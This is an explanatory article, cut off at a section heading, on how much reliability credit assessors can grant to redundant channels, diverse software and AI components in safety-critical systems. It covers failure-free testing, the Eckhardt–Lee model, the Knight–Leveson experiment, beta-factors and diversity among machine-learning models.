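# Reliability credit for redundant AI systems and non-AI safety monitors in safety-critical control

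## What does a reliability claim for a safety system say, and why is it hard to make for AI?

Reliability credit is the reduction in claimed failure probability that a safety assessor allows for a component or design feature. Assessors of nuclear reactors, chemical plants, aircraft and road vehicles routinely decide whether to grant it, as when an operator adds a second pump or a sensor of a different make and wants to claim a lower failure probability. Designers now propose machine-learning components for the same kinds of equipment, for example to spot obstacles in camera images or adjust a plant's controls. Deciding how much credit these components deserve is harder than it was for pumps, and much of the difficulty arises even with a single component.

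A safety function is an action that keeps a hazard from doing harm, such as shutting down a reactor when its coolant pressure falls. Each occasion when the function must act is called a demand. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, separates two kinds of requirement in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. One specifies what the function must do, and the other specifies how likely it must be to do it. Reliability claims concern that likelihood. For a function that acts only on demand, the usual measure is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the function fails on a randomly chosen demand. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives a required pfd of 0.001 for the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Demands on such a system are rare. At one demand a year, this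 pfd means one failed shutdown in a thousand years on average.

Other functions never wait. Flight-control software acts continuously, so engineers count its dangerous failures per hour instead. IEC 61508 sorts both kinds of figure into four bands, the safety integrity levels (SILs), which Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous functions) |
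|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

An operator makes a reliability claim in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes this structure as a hierarchy in which a top claim rests on smaller claims, and those rest on observations, measurements or experiments. If the top claim is that a shutdown system has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 0.001 in a particular plant, the smaller claims might be that the tests resembled the plant's real faults, that someone would have noticed a wrong result, and that the installed version is the one that was tested, and an assessor can challenge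 any of these.

### Credit for a second system

Suppose a pressure vessel has a relief valve that sticks shut on one demand in a hundred, a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.01. The owner adds a second valve of the same size. Either valve alone can relieve the vessel, so protection is lost only if both stick on the same demand. If the valves stick independently, the pair has a pfd of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and an assessor who accepts that figure has given the second valve a hundredfold reliability credit. But if most of the sticking comes from a deposit in the fluid that clogs both valves at once, the pair is hardly better than one valve, and the second should get almost no credit.

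Each valve is a channel, meaning one complete path from input to output that can perform the function by itself. Having more channels than the function needs is redundancy. Multiplying their failure probabilities assumes failure independence. When one deposit clogs both valves, that is a common-cause failure. The owner could make such a failure less likely through diversity, which means having the channels differ in data, design, sensors or operating principle. For example, the owner could replace the second valve with a bursting disc.

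An operator whose system includes AI has similar options. It can run several AI systems side by side, such as three image classifiers that vote, or add a safety monitor, which checks the AI or the equipment it controls and intervenes when a safety limit is threatened. Does running several AI systems together justify claiming a lower failure probability than for one alone? Under what conditions can a conventional, non-AI system serve as an independent safeguard for an AI component? The valve calculation started from a known failure probability of 0.01 for each valve, but even that starting figure is hard to obtain for an AI component.

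### What failure-free testing can support

An assessor who knows nothing about a component's insides can still test it. Suppose its pfd is p. It then passes one random demand with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor wants enough tests that a component as bad as p would be unlikely to get through them all, and so picks a small number α and requires

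(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α.

Taking logarithms gives the smallest sufficient number of tests:

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

At 99% confidence (α = 0.01), claiming a pfd of 0.001 requires about 4,600 failure-free demands, and claiming 0.0001 requires about 46,000. For small p, the formula is close to 4.6/p, or 3/p at 95% confidence, so reducing the claimed pfd by a factor of ten requires ten times as many failure-free demands.

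The standard's own guidance is consistent with this. Daniels and Tudor reprint a table from an annex to IEC 61508 that gives 46,000 failure-free demands for SIL 3 and 460,000 for SIL 4, at 99% confidence, for the strict end of each band. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2022), by the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, gives a number "of the order of 50,000" for a failure probability of 0.0001 per demand. The document is a common position of nuclear regulators and their technical advisers from nine countries.

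A claim of 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.001 means that a component with a pfd of 0.001 or worse would have had at most a 1% chance of producing so clean a record. It does not mean there is a 99% chance that the pfd is below 0.001. Calculating a probability for the pfd itself also requires a prior opinion about the component.

Good components can also fail the test. A component with a true pfd of 0.0005, half the permitted value, has only about a one in ten chance of getting through 4,600 demands without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), on the testing of AI systems, supposes a true failure probability of about half the permitted one and limits both the risk of passing a bad system and the risk of failing a good one. Its test tolerates some failures but needs more cases. By the confidence interval it uses, a target of 0.001 at 99% confidence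 takes upwards of 13,000 random cases. Bloomfield and Rushby call the number of tests needed once failures appear "astronomical", which seems too strong as a description of the arithmetic. The obstacle is more a practical one, because safety-critical work commonly requires the removal of every known fault, as Littlewood and Wright, of City University's Centre for Software Reliability, point out. After a failure the developers repair the software, and the assessor has a new version to test.

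For functions that operate continuously, the testing needed can take impractically long. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of commercial aircraft, where catastrophic failures must be no more frequent than about 10⁻⁹ per hour. If a system has run for n hours without failure, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of surviving another n hours. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would therefore take about a billion hours of testing, or some 115,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running in parallel, the testing would take more than a century.

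### What the tests assume

This arithmetic depends on conditions that the tester must establish separately. EDF Energy (2024) uses such tests to build confidence in devices from outside manufacturers. It generates the tests at random from an operational profile, which is a probabilistic model of how the device will be used in service. Each test must be independent of those before it, and a correctness checker, or oracle, must catch every failure. The system in service must also be the one that passed the tests.

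Drawing test demands from real use is laborious even for a reactor trip system, because real demands are too rare to supply the sample. The Regulator Task Force expects that testers may have to generate them with software that simulates plant faults, which itself needs validation. For a camera-based component, the demands are street scenes or runways in every weather, and nobody can write down their distribution exactly. As a partial remedy, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes sorting test cases into classes, modelling how often each class occurs in service, and re-weighting the results to match. This can correct for testing too often in sunny weather, but not for leaving out a kind of scene that no one thought to include.

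Independence is probably the easiest condition to relax. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive bounds on pfd that account for the assessor's doubt about whether the tests are independent. The bounds apply when testing reveals no failures.

The oracle, the means of deciding whether a test output is correct, is a bigger worry for AI than for older software. Testers can check whether a trip system opened the breakers, but deciding whether a blurred shape at the edge of an image is a pedestrian may require judgement. If the labellers of the test images make the same mistake as the labellers of the training images, the test will count that mistake as a success.

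Daniels and Tudor argue that a "failure rate" borrowed from hardware is misleading for software, because software does not wear out and a program that fails in given circumstances will fail every time they recur. One of their examples is a program with a 16-bit counter that works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. By the formula above, those 65,535 successes would have supported a pfd below 0.0001. Another of their examples is a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a fault by 28 February 2020. Civil aviation largely agrees with them. Its guidelines give conventional software no failure probability and set a level of development rigour instead, as Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*.

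The usual reply locates the randomness in the demands. A trained model that no longer learns always returns the same output for the same input, Pai notes, but nobody knows which input will come next. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, write the pfd of a classifier as

pfd = Σ 1[f(x) ≠ g(x)] · Op(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, f(x) is the network's answer, g(x) is the right answer, the bracket counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and Op(x) is the probability of meeting x in operation. In machine learning this quantity is the generalisation error, a familiar measure of performance on unseen data. The reply seems sound, and the counter example even loses some of its force here, since a fixed image classifier typically keeps no memory between pictures. The leap-year example keeps all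 of its force. The formula holds only for the Op(x) that the tester sampled, and an environment that changes has a different one.

In Pai's worked example, a neural network looks for "No Entry" signs at an airport and helps to warn the crew of a taxiing aircraft. The pilot is still the main safeguard, and the loss of the warning counts as a minor failure. Even so, when Pai divides the permitted failure probability among the parts of the system, the network's share is 0.0002 per flight. Showing with 99% confidence that the network meets this limit takes about 23,000 trials without a failure, according to the failure-free formula.

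### Examining the design

Assessors can certify aircraft software without testing it for 115,000 years because they also examine its specification and code. As Bloomfield and Rushby explain, engineers write down what the software must do, show that the specification meets those requirements and that the code meets the specification, and check that nothing else in the code can do harm. If this work is done well, the assessor gains confidence that the software has few or no faults, and software without faults does not fail.

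If an assessor is 95% sure that a system has no dangerous fault, its chance of surviving any number of hours is at least 95% before testing begins. Testing addresses the remaining 5% of doubt. Conservative Bayesian inference calculates the chance of survival after testing by taking the worst case compatible with what the assessor is prepared to believe. On the least favourable assumption about the 5%, n failure-free hours give the system about a 96% chance of surviving another 10n hours. For an assessor with no prior view of the design, the same record gives only an even chance of surviving another n hours.

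Bloomfield and Rushby add a second step, which they call bootstrapping. A new aircraft type might initially need support for only its first year's 100,000 flight hours, rather than its whole fleet's lifetime. Testing for 10,000 hours can support that first year, and the first year's flying then supports the next. They report that Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, considers bootstrapping unsound when it rests on tests and accumulated experience alone, but accepts it when there is also justified prior confidence. His objection is serious for AI because that prior confidence is missing.

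For some ordinary programs, engineers can calculate the failure probability from the code. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes methods that follow the paths through a program, compute the exact probability of failure where the mathematics is manageable, and sample only the remaining regions. These methods require a program that splits into a tractable set of paths and a definition of failure that can be checked on each path.

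Trained models usually offer neither. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, begins with the missing specification. People use machine learning for tasks such as recognising objects because they cannot state the right output for every input. If they could, they could probably write ordinary software instead. The requirement is something like "find the humans in the image", and the training data has to supply the rest. A reviewer therefore has no complete specification to check the model against.

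The reviewer also cannot trace a design decision through to the model's behaviour. In conventional code, an engineer wrote each line for a reason that a colleague can check. A neural network's numerical weights come from an optimisation procedure, and Adelard considers it infeasible to follow how a deficiency in an input leads to an error in the output. Static analysis can still prove that the program running the model will not crash, but it does not examine the learned behaviour, so the assessor mostly relies on black-box testing for the model itself. Test results are hard to generalise because the output can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs, so two correct answers are weak evidence about the inputs in between.

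Participants in a regulatory exercise on AI in nuclear plant operations judged that explainability supports a safety justification but is not enough by itself where the safety implications are high (OECD NEA, *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*).

Zhao and colleagues propose to rebuild the prior confidence from the way developers gathered the data and built, trained and verified the network, and then to apply conservative Bayesian inference as for conventional software. They split a network's error into a part due to the choice of architecture, a part due to imperfect training, and a part that no classifier could remove because the right answers are themselves uncertain, as when two people label the same picture differently. Good development can aim to bring only the first two to zero. The favourable arithmetic above depended on the hope of a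 pfd of exactly zero, which an assessor may have for conventional software. A classifier can at best reach the irreducible error, and unless that is tiny, it will eventually cause a failure over a long service life.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, measure how robust a classifier's answers are to small changes in the input and combine those measurements with the operational profile to estimate the probability of misclassification per random input. They tested the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle, and they also list the difficulties of assessing a model's reliability. Despite such attempts, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US stated jointly in CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC (2024) that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability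 of an AI component within a system. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise judge the necessary understanding infeasible for now and prefer to trust the AI as little as possible and rely on the system around it.

### How test results lapse

Suppose an operator has nonetheless collected 46,000 failure-free demands. That record applies to one model and one distribution of inputs, and both tend to change. Cameras age, plants change their fuel or feedstock, and new kinds of vehicle appear on the road. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish data drift, in which the original data no longer represents what the system meets in operation, from model drift, in which the model no longer faithfully represents the process it was meant to capture. In either case, the old tests sampled conditions that no longer hold. The pfd may have risen without any change to the software, and the record would not show it.

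Retraining is the natural response to drift, but it removes the other support for the reliability claim. A programmer who repairs a conventional program can often show that the change affects only one function, and can limit the new tests accordingly. Adelard finds that changing a trained model or its data alters the model's behaviour across all inputs, including those it used to get right, and that predicting the effect is infeasible for all but the simplest models. Each retrained version therefore has to be tested again in full. An operator who retrains every three months, and who relies on failure-free testing to claim a pfd of 0.0001 at 99% confidence, needs about 184,000 representative demands a year, each with a trustworthy verdict and none resulting in failure.

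## Why does duplicating a system not multiply its reliability?

Suppose a plant has a shutdown channel with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0001. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives this as the original requirement for the software protection system at Sizewell B, for which the regulator later accepted 0.001. The owner adds an equally reliable second channel, and either one can shut the plant down alone. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.00000001 for the pair, a ten-thousandfold credit for the second channel. Nobody could check that figure by testing, because it would take about 460 million failure-free demands to reach 99% confidence, so the claim rests almost entirely on the multiplication.

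The full rule for the chance that both channels fail is

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

The shortcut replaces the last term with B's ordinary failure probability. This assumes that the valves fail independently, which is not true of two valves that one deposit can clog. Depending on how the failures overlap, the pair's pfd can be anywhere from 0 to 0.0001. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at very high reliabilities. They also consider the subjective arguments for it too weak to make it an axiom.

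### Wear and design faults

The assumption that redundant units fail independently is most plausible for hardware that wears out. Two pumps of the same make have separate bearings that wear at different rates, so the failure of one has little to do with the state of the other. According to the NASA study *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, redundancy brings large gains against this kind of failure, but the same conclusion does not follow for software.

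Software fails because of mistakes in its design, and a copy contains the same mistakes as the original. If two computers run the same program on the same readings, a demand that triggers a fault in one also triggers it in the other. The same holds for two copies of a trained model. Hardware can have design faults too, so two pumps with the same undersized shaft may both break under the same load.

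Duplicating software can help somewhat when the copies do not receive exactly the same inputs. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the software slightly out of step. Running them this way tolerated 82% of the failures caused by software, because many of them depended on the momentary state of one machine. It would not help with a formula that is wrong over a whole range of pressures.

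The usual defence against faults of that kind is N-version programming, in which separate teams write the program from the same requirements, without talking to each other, and the versions run side by side. Airbus used diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340, although the aircraft's certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because, according to Littlewood and colleagues, keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is itself a defence against mistakes in the requirements.

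### Why isolated teams still fail together

Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that program versions written by separate teams do not necessarily have statistically independent failures, even if the teams are perfectly isolated. Early advocates of N-version programming had tended to assume that isolation would make the failures independent.

Their model draws a demand x at random from the operational profile and a program at random from all those that developers might have written to the specification. The key quantity is the difficulty θ(x), the probability that a program drawn this way fails on x. If a thousand teams wrote versions and a hundred of those versions failed on x, the difficulty of x would be about 0.1.

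A single random version on a random demand then fails with probability E[θ], the average difficulty over the operational profile. Now let two teams work in complete isolation. On a given demand x, each version fails with probability θ(x), and neither team's work affects the other's, so both versions fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over demands gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

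The naive calculation uses the product E[θ]² and omits the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs from one demand to another. Because the variance cannot be negative, versions developed in isolation fail together, on average, at least as often as independent versions would. The two rates are equal only if every demand is equally hard.

Versions can fail independently on each demand and still be dependent overall, because the assessor does not know which demand is coming. When one version fails, the demand is more likely to have been a hard one, so the other version is more likely to have failed too.

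For example, let θ be 0.1 on 1% of demands and 0.0001 on the rest. The average difficulty is

E[θ] = 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011,

which is the pfd of one channel. Squaring it gives 0.0000012 for an independent pair. But the model gives

E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.0001.

The second channel reduces the pfd by a factor of 11, but it would have reduced it by a factor of about 900 if the channels failed independently. Almost all the double failures come from the hard 1% of demands. When one version has failed, the demand was hard with 91% probability, and the other version fails on one in ten hard demands, so the other version's chance of failing rises from 0.0011 to about 0.09.

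If nearly all failures come from hard demands of difficulty d, adding a second version reduces the probability of failure on demand (pfd) by a factor of roughly 1/d, however rare those demands are. Halving the number of hard demands would halve the pfd of both a single channel and the pair, so the credit for the second channel would stay the same. Littlewood and colleagues give a small example with five demands, the hardest of which have difficulties of 0.6 and 0.7. One version has a pfd of 0.0058 and a pair has a pfd of 0.0037, so the second version cuts the pfd by less than half.

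The model gives a reason not to multiply failure probabilities, but an assessor can seldom use it to calculate a replacement number. Estimating θ(x) for a new project would require many independently written versions, and no project pays for those. The formula is also an average over random pairs, and a particular pair might share no failures or all of them. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the reliability of the actual pair has to be measured, which requires the same testing calculations as for a single system. The derivation doesn't assume that people wrote the versions, so it also applies to trained models, which find some inputs harder than others too. With trained models, it takes little effort to run many of them on the same inputs and count how many fail on each.

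### Using two different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's two teams differ only by accident. A project can also make them differ deliberately, for instance by giving them different programming languages, algorithms or sensors. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to this case in 1989. Each development method now has its own difficulty function, θA for method A and θB for method B. On a given demand both versions fail with probability θA(x)θB(x), and averaging gives

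P(both fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when the demands that are hard for one method tend to be easier than average for the other, and the pair is then more reliable than if the two failed independently. For example, one program might compute an angle from its cosine, which loses precision near 0° and 180°, and the other from its sine, which loses precision near 90°. The hard regions are separate for a mathematical reason, which an engineer could cite in a safety case.

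Suppose that in the earlier example the 1% of demands that are hard for method B are all different from the 1% that are hard for method A. The pair then has a pfd of about 0.0000002, which is nearly six times better than independence would give and about 5,000 times better than one channel. But if a tenth of the demands that are hard for A are also hard for B, the pfd rises to 0.00001, which is only about a hundred times better than one channel and eight times worse than independence. The covariance is zero only when the overlap is what chance would produce, which here means that one in a hundred of the demands that are hard for A is also hard for B. So an assessor who wants to claim even independence has to show that the demands that are hard for one method are almost never hard for the other.

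A weaker result in favour of forced diversity needs no such evidence. Since θAθB can never exceed the average of θA² and θB², a mixed pair is on average at least as reliable as the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair. If the two methods look about equally good and the project has no other reason to prefer one, it might as well use both. This result supports a design choice but doesn't provide a figure for a safety case.

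### Voting among three channels

If any channel can act alone, any channel can also cause a false shutdown. And for functions that must keep running, such as flight control, the system needs some way to choose between conflicting outputs. The common solution is two-out-of-three voting, in which the system follows the majority. It fails when at least two channels fail on the same demand. Under the Eckhardt–Lee assumptions, the probability of this on a demand of difficulty θ is

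3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³ = 3θ² − 2θ³,

where the first term covers exactly two failures and the second covers three. Averaging over the demands of the worked example gives these figures:

| Arrangement | Pfd if failures were independent | Pfd in the Eckhardt–Lee model |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| Two channels, either sufficient | 0.0000012 | 0.0001 |
| Three channels, any one sufficient | 0.0000000013 | 0.00001 |
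| Two-out-of-three voting | 0.0000036 | 0.00028 |

Voting reduces the probability of failure about fourfold compared with one channel, whereas independence would have reduced it about 300-fold. When more than half of all versions would get a demand wrong, adding versions to the vote makes the wrong answer more likely. If θ is 0.7, as on the worst demand in the example with five demands, a single version fails 70% of the time and a majority of three fails 78% of the time.

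These figures assume that two failed channels outvote the third, which happens only if they give the same wrong answer. When the output is a number or a category, two failed channels may well disagree with each other, leaving no majority. If two wrong answers match one time in ten, the probability that a wrong answer wins the vote is at most 3E[θ²] × 0.1, or 0.00003 in the example, about a ninth of the previous figure. In the remaining failures, the voter can detect a fault but cannot identify the right answer.

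*The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) quotes guidance from IEC 61508 on what to do when versions disagree. If the system has a safe state, meaning a condition such as shutdown in which the hazard cannot occur, the designer can require all versions to agree and go to the safe state whenever they do not. An aircraft in flight has no safe state, so its designer has to use majority voting or another method, such as taking the middle value or freezing the output until the channels agree again. When the output is yes or no, such as whether to trip a reactor, two versions that are both wrong always give the same answer, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

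### The Knight–Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986, reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program.

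The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of another program that had already been tested on several million cases. A run counted as a failure if any of its 241 output values was wrong. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was correct on just over 99% of the inputs.

Two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases. Given their individual failure rates, about 126 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. The excess was about a hundred standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

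The shared faults were mostly misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the comparison. Some others, checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle can be 180° as well as 0°. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 were on test cases that the first program also failed. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed first all appeared in programs from both universities. This fits the idea of hard demands rather well, although the experiment did not specifically test the Eckhardt–Lee model.

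Diversity still helped. The average probability of failure was 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a majority of three, roughly a seventeenfold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have given an improvement of more than 600-fold. Reliability also varied widely around the averages, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some of the three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. An assessor judging one particular system therefore cannot claim the average gain for it.

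### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson eventually answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the criticisms at length.

Critics objected that the students had worked casually and tested too little, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the common faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. In one of these, with 18 programs and 100 test inputs, single programs failed on 27% of the inputs and majority votes among three programs failed on 20%. In a later UCLA study with six programming languages, the critics counted identical faults but did not test whether failures coincided. They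 found few such faults and took this as evidence that the independence assumption can hold. However, different faults can cause failures on the same input, as several did in the Knight–Leveson programs. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

Another objection concerned the definition of failure. Mark Joseph, one of the critics, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if similar errors coincide, so cases in which the failed programs disagreed should not count. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no output when it should has failed. Otherwise, they wrote, one could make any program arbitrarily reliable by having it abort every time. They are clearly right about systems without a safe state. Joseph's count is the relevant one for the safety of a reactor that can shut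 down when its channels disagree, though the shutdowns would reduce its output. In any case, a second analysis, with voting on each output value separately, gave the same results as the original.

A NASA-sponsored team, which included one of the critics, later ran the same kind of analysis on 20 programs from a more disciplined process, using 921,000 inputs, and also rejected independence. Voting reduced the failure probability from 0.006 to 0.0002, about thirtyfold. Knight and Leveson therefore seem to have won the statistical argument. They claimed only that independence failed for their application, and they left open the possibility that N-version programming might be useful. Neither side had measured whether it is worth its cost compared with more testing of one version.

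The result also held when AI coding agents wrote the programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the agents the same specification and tested 48 of the resulting programs on a million inputs. They found 429 coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Majority voting reduced the mean number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131.

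### Thousands of programs from a contest

The human experiments all had at most a few dozen programs for one task. Van der Meulen found many more in the Online Judge, a website that sets programming problems and automatically marks the answers. By May 2004 it had collected about 2.5 million submissions to some 1,500 problems, mostly from people aged 18 to 25. He analysed more than sixty of these problems, running each author's first submission on a benchmark of typically 2,500 or 10,000 demands. One popular problem had submissions from about 13,500 authors.

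The pool was large enough that he could remove the least reliable programs step by step, recalculating the gain from a random pair each time. Unreliable programs failed almost independently of each other. For reliable programs, adding a second version reduced the probability of an undetected failure by about a hundredfold on average. At a probability of failure on demand of 0.0001, the reduction would have been ten thousandfold if failures had been independent.

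This pattern makes sense if careless mistakes vary from person to person, while the mistakes that survive in good programs come from the same few difficult parts of the problem. Safety systems are built from good components, so the figure obtained by multiplying failure probabilities is furthest from the real one in the systems where assessors most want to use it.

Writing the versions in different programming languages added little, at least among C, C++ and Pascal. Checks built into the program to catch implausible results helped less than a second version, and far less consistently. Van der Meulen describes it as fairly random whether a check catches the faults that programmers made.

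The contest programs are tiny, and nobody controlled how the programmers worked, so the hundredfold figure is probably more useful as evidence that gains level off than as an estimate for a reactor. Studies with more realistic software are scarce and give mixed results. Littlewood and colleagues report an experiment with professional programmers in which a second version masked about 70% of the first version's failures, a gain of only about threefold. Van der Meulen summarises a study of bug reports for four off-the-shelf database servers that found very few bugs affecting more than one product and none that caused failures in more than two, but bug reports do not give failure probabilities.

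### The beta-factor

A risk model of a whole plant contains far too many components for an analyst to study the difficulty function of each. Such models need a simple correction for shared failures, and one of the oldest is the beta-factor. Bao, Shorthill and colleagues (2022), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, explain it as part of a method for digital systems in nuclear plants. Let Q be the total failure probability of one component. A fraction β of this is due to causes that disable every component in the group at once, and the rest is independent. For two channels, either of which is sufficient,

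P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

With Q = 0.0001 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.00001 and the second is about 0.000000008. The independent part hardly matters, so the credit for the second channel is close to 1/β, or tenfold. β would have to be well below 0.0001 for the total to get near the naive product of 0.00000001.

For a pair, β plays nearly the same role as the chance that the second version fails once the first has failed, which was about 0.09 in the worked example. With three channels, the beta-factor and Eckhardt–Lee models give different results, because the beta-factor treats every shared failure as a failure of the whole group. With β set to 0.09, the beta-factor formula would give about 0.0001 both for two-out-of-three voting, where the Eckhardt–Lee figure is 0.00028, and for three channels of which any one is sufficient, where the Eckhardt–Lee figure is 0.00001. The beta-factor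 is therefore too optimistic in the first case and too pessimistic in the second. More elaborate models can represent the failure of some components but not others, but they need more data.

Even the beta-factor model requires a component's total failure probability and β, the share of its failures that also affect other components in its group. For pumps and valves, an analyst can look for that share in operating records. If β is about 0.1, thirty recorded failures would be expected to include only three shared ones, so a usable estimate requires a long operating history or data from many similar plants. The model also assumes that all components in a group are alike. Two channels that share a maintenance crew and a third that has its own do not fit well into one group. Bao and colleagues use a modified version in which a component can belong to several groups, each with its own β.

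There are few records of shared software failures, so some analysts score β by judgement. Bao and colleagues adapt a method, an ancestor of the hardware guidance in IEC 61508, that grades a system on eight defences, such as separation, testing and safety culture, and adds up the scores. For hardware, β can range from 0.001 to 0.3. For software, they raised the upper limit to 0.999 and gave most weight to diversity and differences in input. If a group of redundant copies gets the worst grade on these two defences and the best on the other six, β is still about 0.48, so a second copy only roughly halves the chance of failure.

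The grades have to reflect how the channels are likely to fail, and different product names are poor evidence of that. Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, recall that in 1990 four mathematics programs, Macsyma, Maple, Mathematica and Reduce, gave the same incorrect results, although different companies had developed them in different programming languages. Under their framework, analysts group components by shared inputs, shared functional requirements and shared design before assigning any numbers. The numbers still depend on judgement, because engineers chose the weights and no record of software failures has confirmed them.

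## How often do different AI models fail on the same inputs?

Because many trained models can cheaply process the same inputs, several research groups have counted how often different models fail together.

*N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (Machida, 2019) applies N-version programming to trained models. Copies of one model fail together when given the same input, so the channels must either use different models, which Machida calls model diversity, or receive different samples of the same scene, for example from two cameras (input diversity). Machida measures model diversity by the share of the more accurate model's errors that the other model also makes. If two classifiers are each wrong on 20% of images and half of those errors coincide, both are wrong on 10%. If the errors were independent, only a fifth of them would coincide, and both would be wrong on 4%.

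### Six ways to make the channels differ

Each way of separating the channels removes some shared causes of failure and leaves others in place.

| What differs | Shared cause it removes | Shared causes it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | Accidents of one training run | Network design, training data, labels, hard inputs |
| Architecture or learning algorithm | Weaknesses of one design, such as missing small objects | Training data, labels, hard inputs |
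| Training data | Gaps and labelling slips in one dataset | Labelling rules, scenes missing from every dataset, a common pretrained base model |
| Altered inputs | Sensitivity to exact pixels or position | The model itself, and anything the camera did not capture |
| Sensor type | Conditions that blind one sensor, such as darkness | Labels and scenes common to both training sets, weather that degrades both sensors |
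| Task | Mistakes specific to one question about the scene | The same input image, and often the same base model |

The easiest way to get several different neural networks is to train the same design more than once. Training starts from random weights, so five runs produce five slightly different networks, known as a deep ensemble. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on protecting autonomous systems at run time, treats deep ensembles as a way to estimate uncertainty. When the five networks disagree, the output is doubtful and the system can respond. However, the method gives no deterministic guarantee, and an input that misleads all five networks in the same way produces no disagreement.

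Training each channel on separate data should in principle remove more shared causes of failure, but dividing the data makes each channel weaker. *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* (Machida, 2019) notes that developers normally use all the data they have to build the best single model. If the channels share data, a fault in it can reach every channel. *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data* (Chan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem for data with wrong labels, missing items and duplicates.

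Networks can share causes of failure even when their training datasets have no images in common. If two annotation companies follow the same rulebook, and it tells them to mark only people who are standing or walking, networks trained on either dataset may overlook someone sitting on the kerb. Developers also tend to start with a network that someone else has trained on a large public dataset, then adjust it with their own images. Two suppliers who start from the same base model may inherit the same weaknesses without knowing it.

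Using a different sensor or task looks more promising. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, works in the dark, when a camera may detect nothing. Two networks could also do different tasks, with one detecting vehicles and the other marking the free road surface. An overturned lorry may not resemble any vehicle in the training data, but it still covers the road, so the second network could stop the car. The measurements below vary the model, its training data or its input image, but not the type of sensor or the task, so the case for changing those rests on engineering judgement.

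### Digits and road signs

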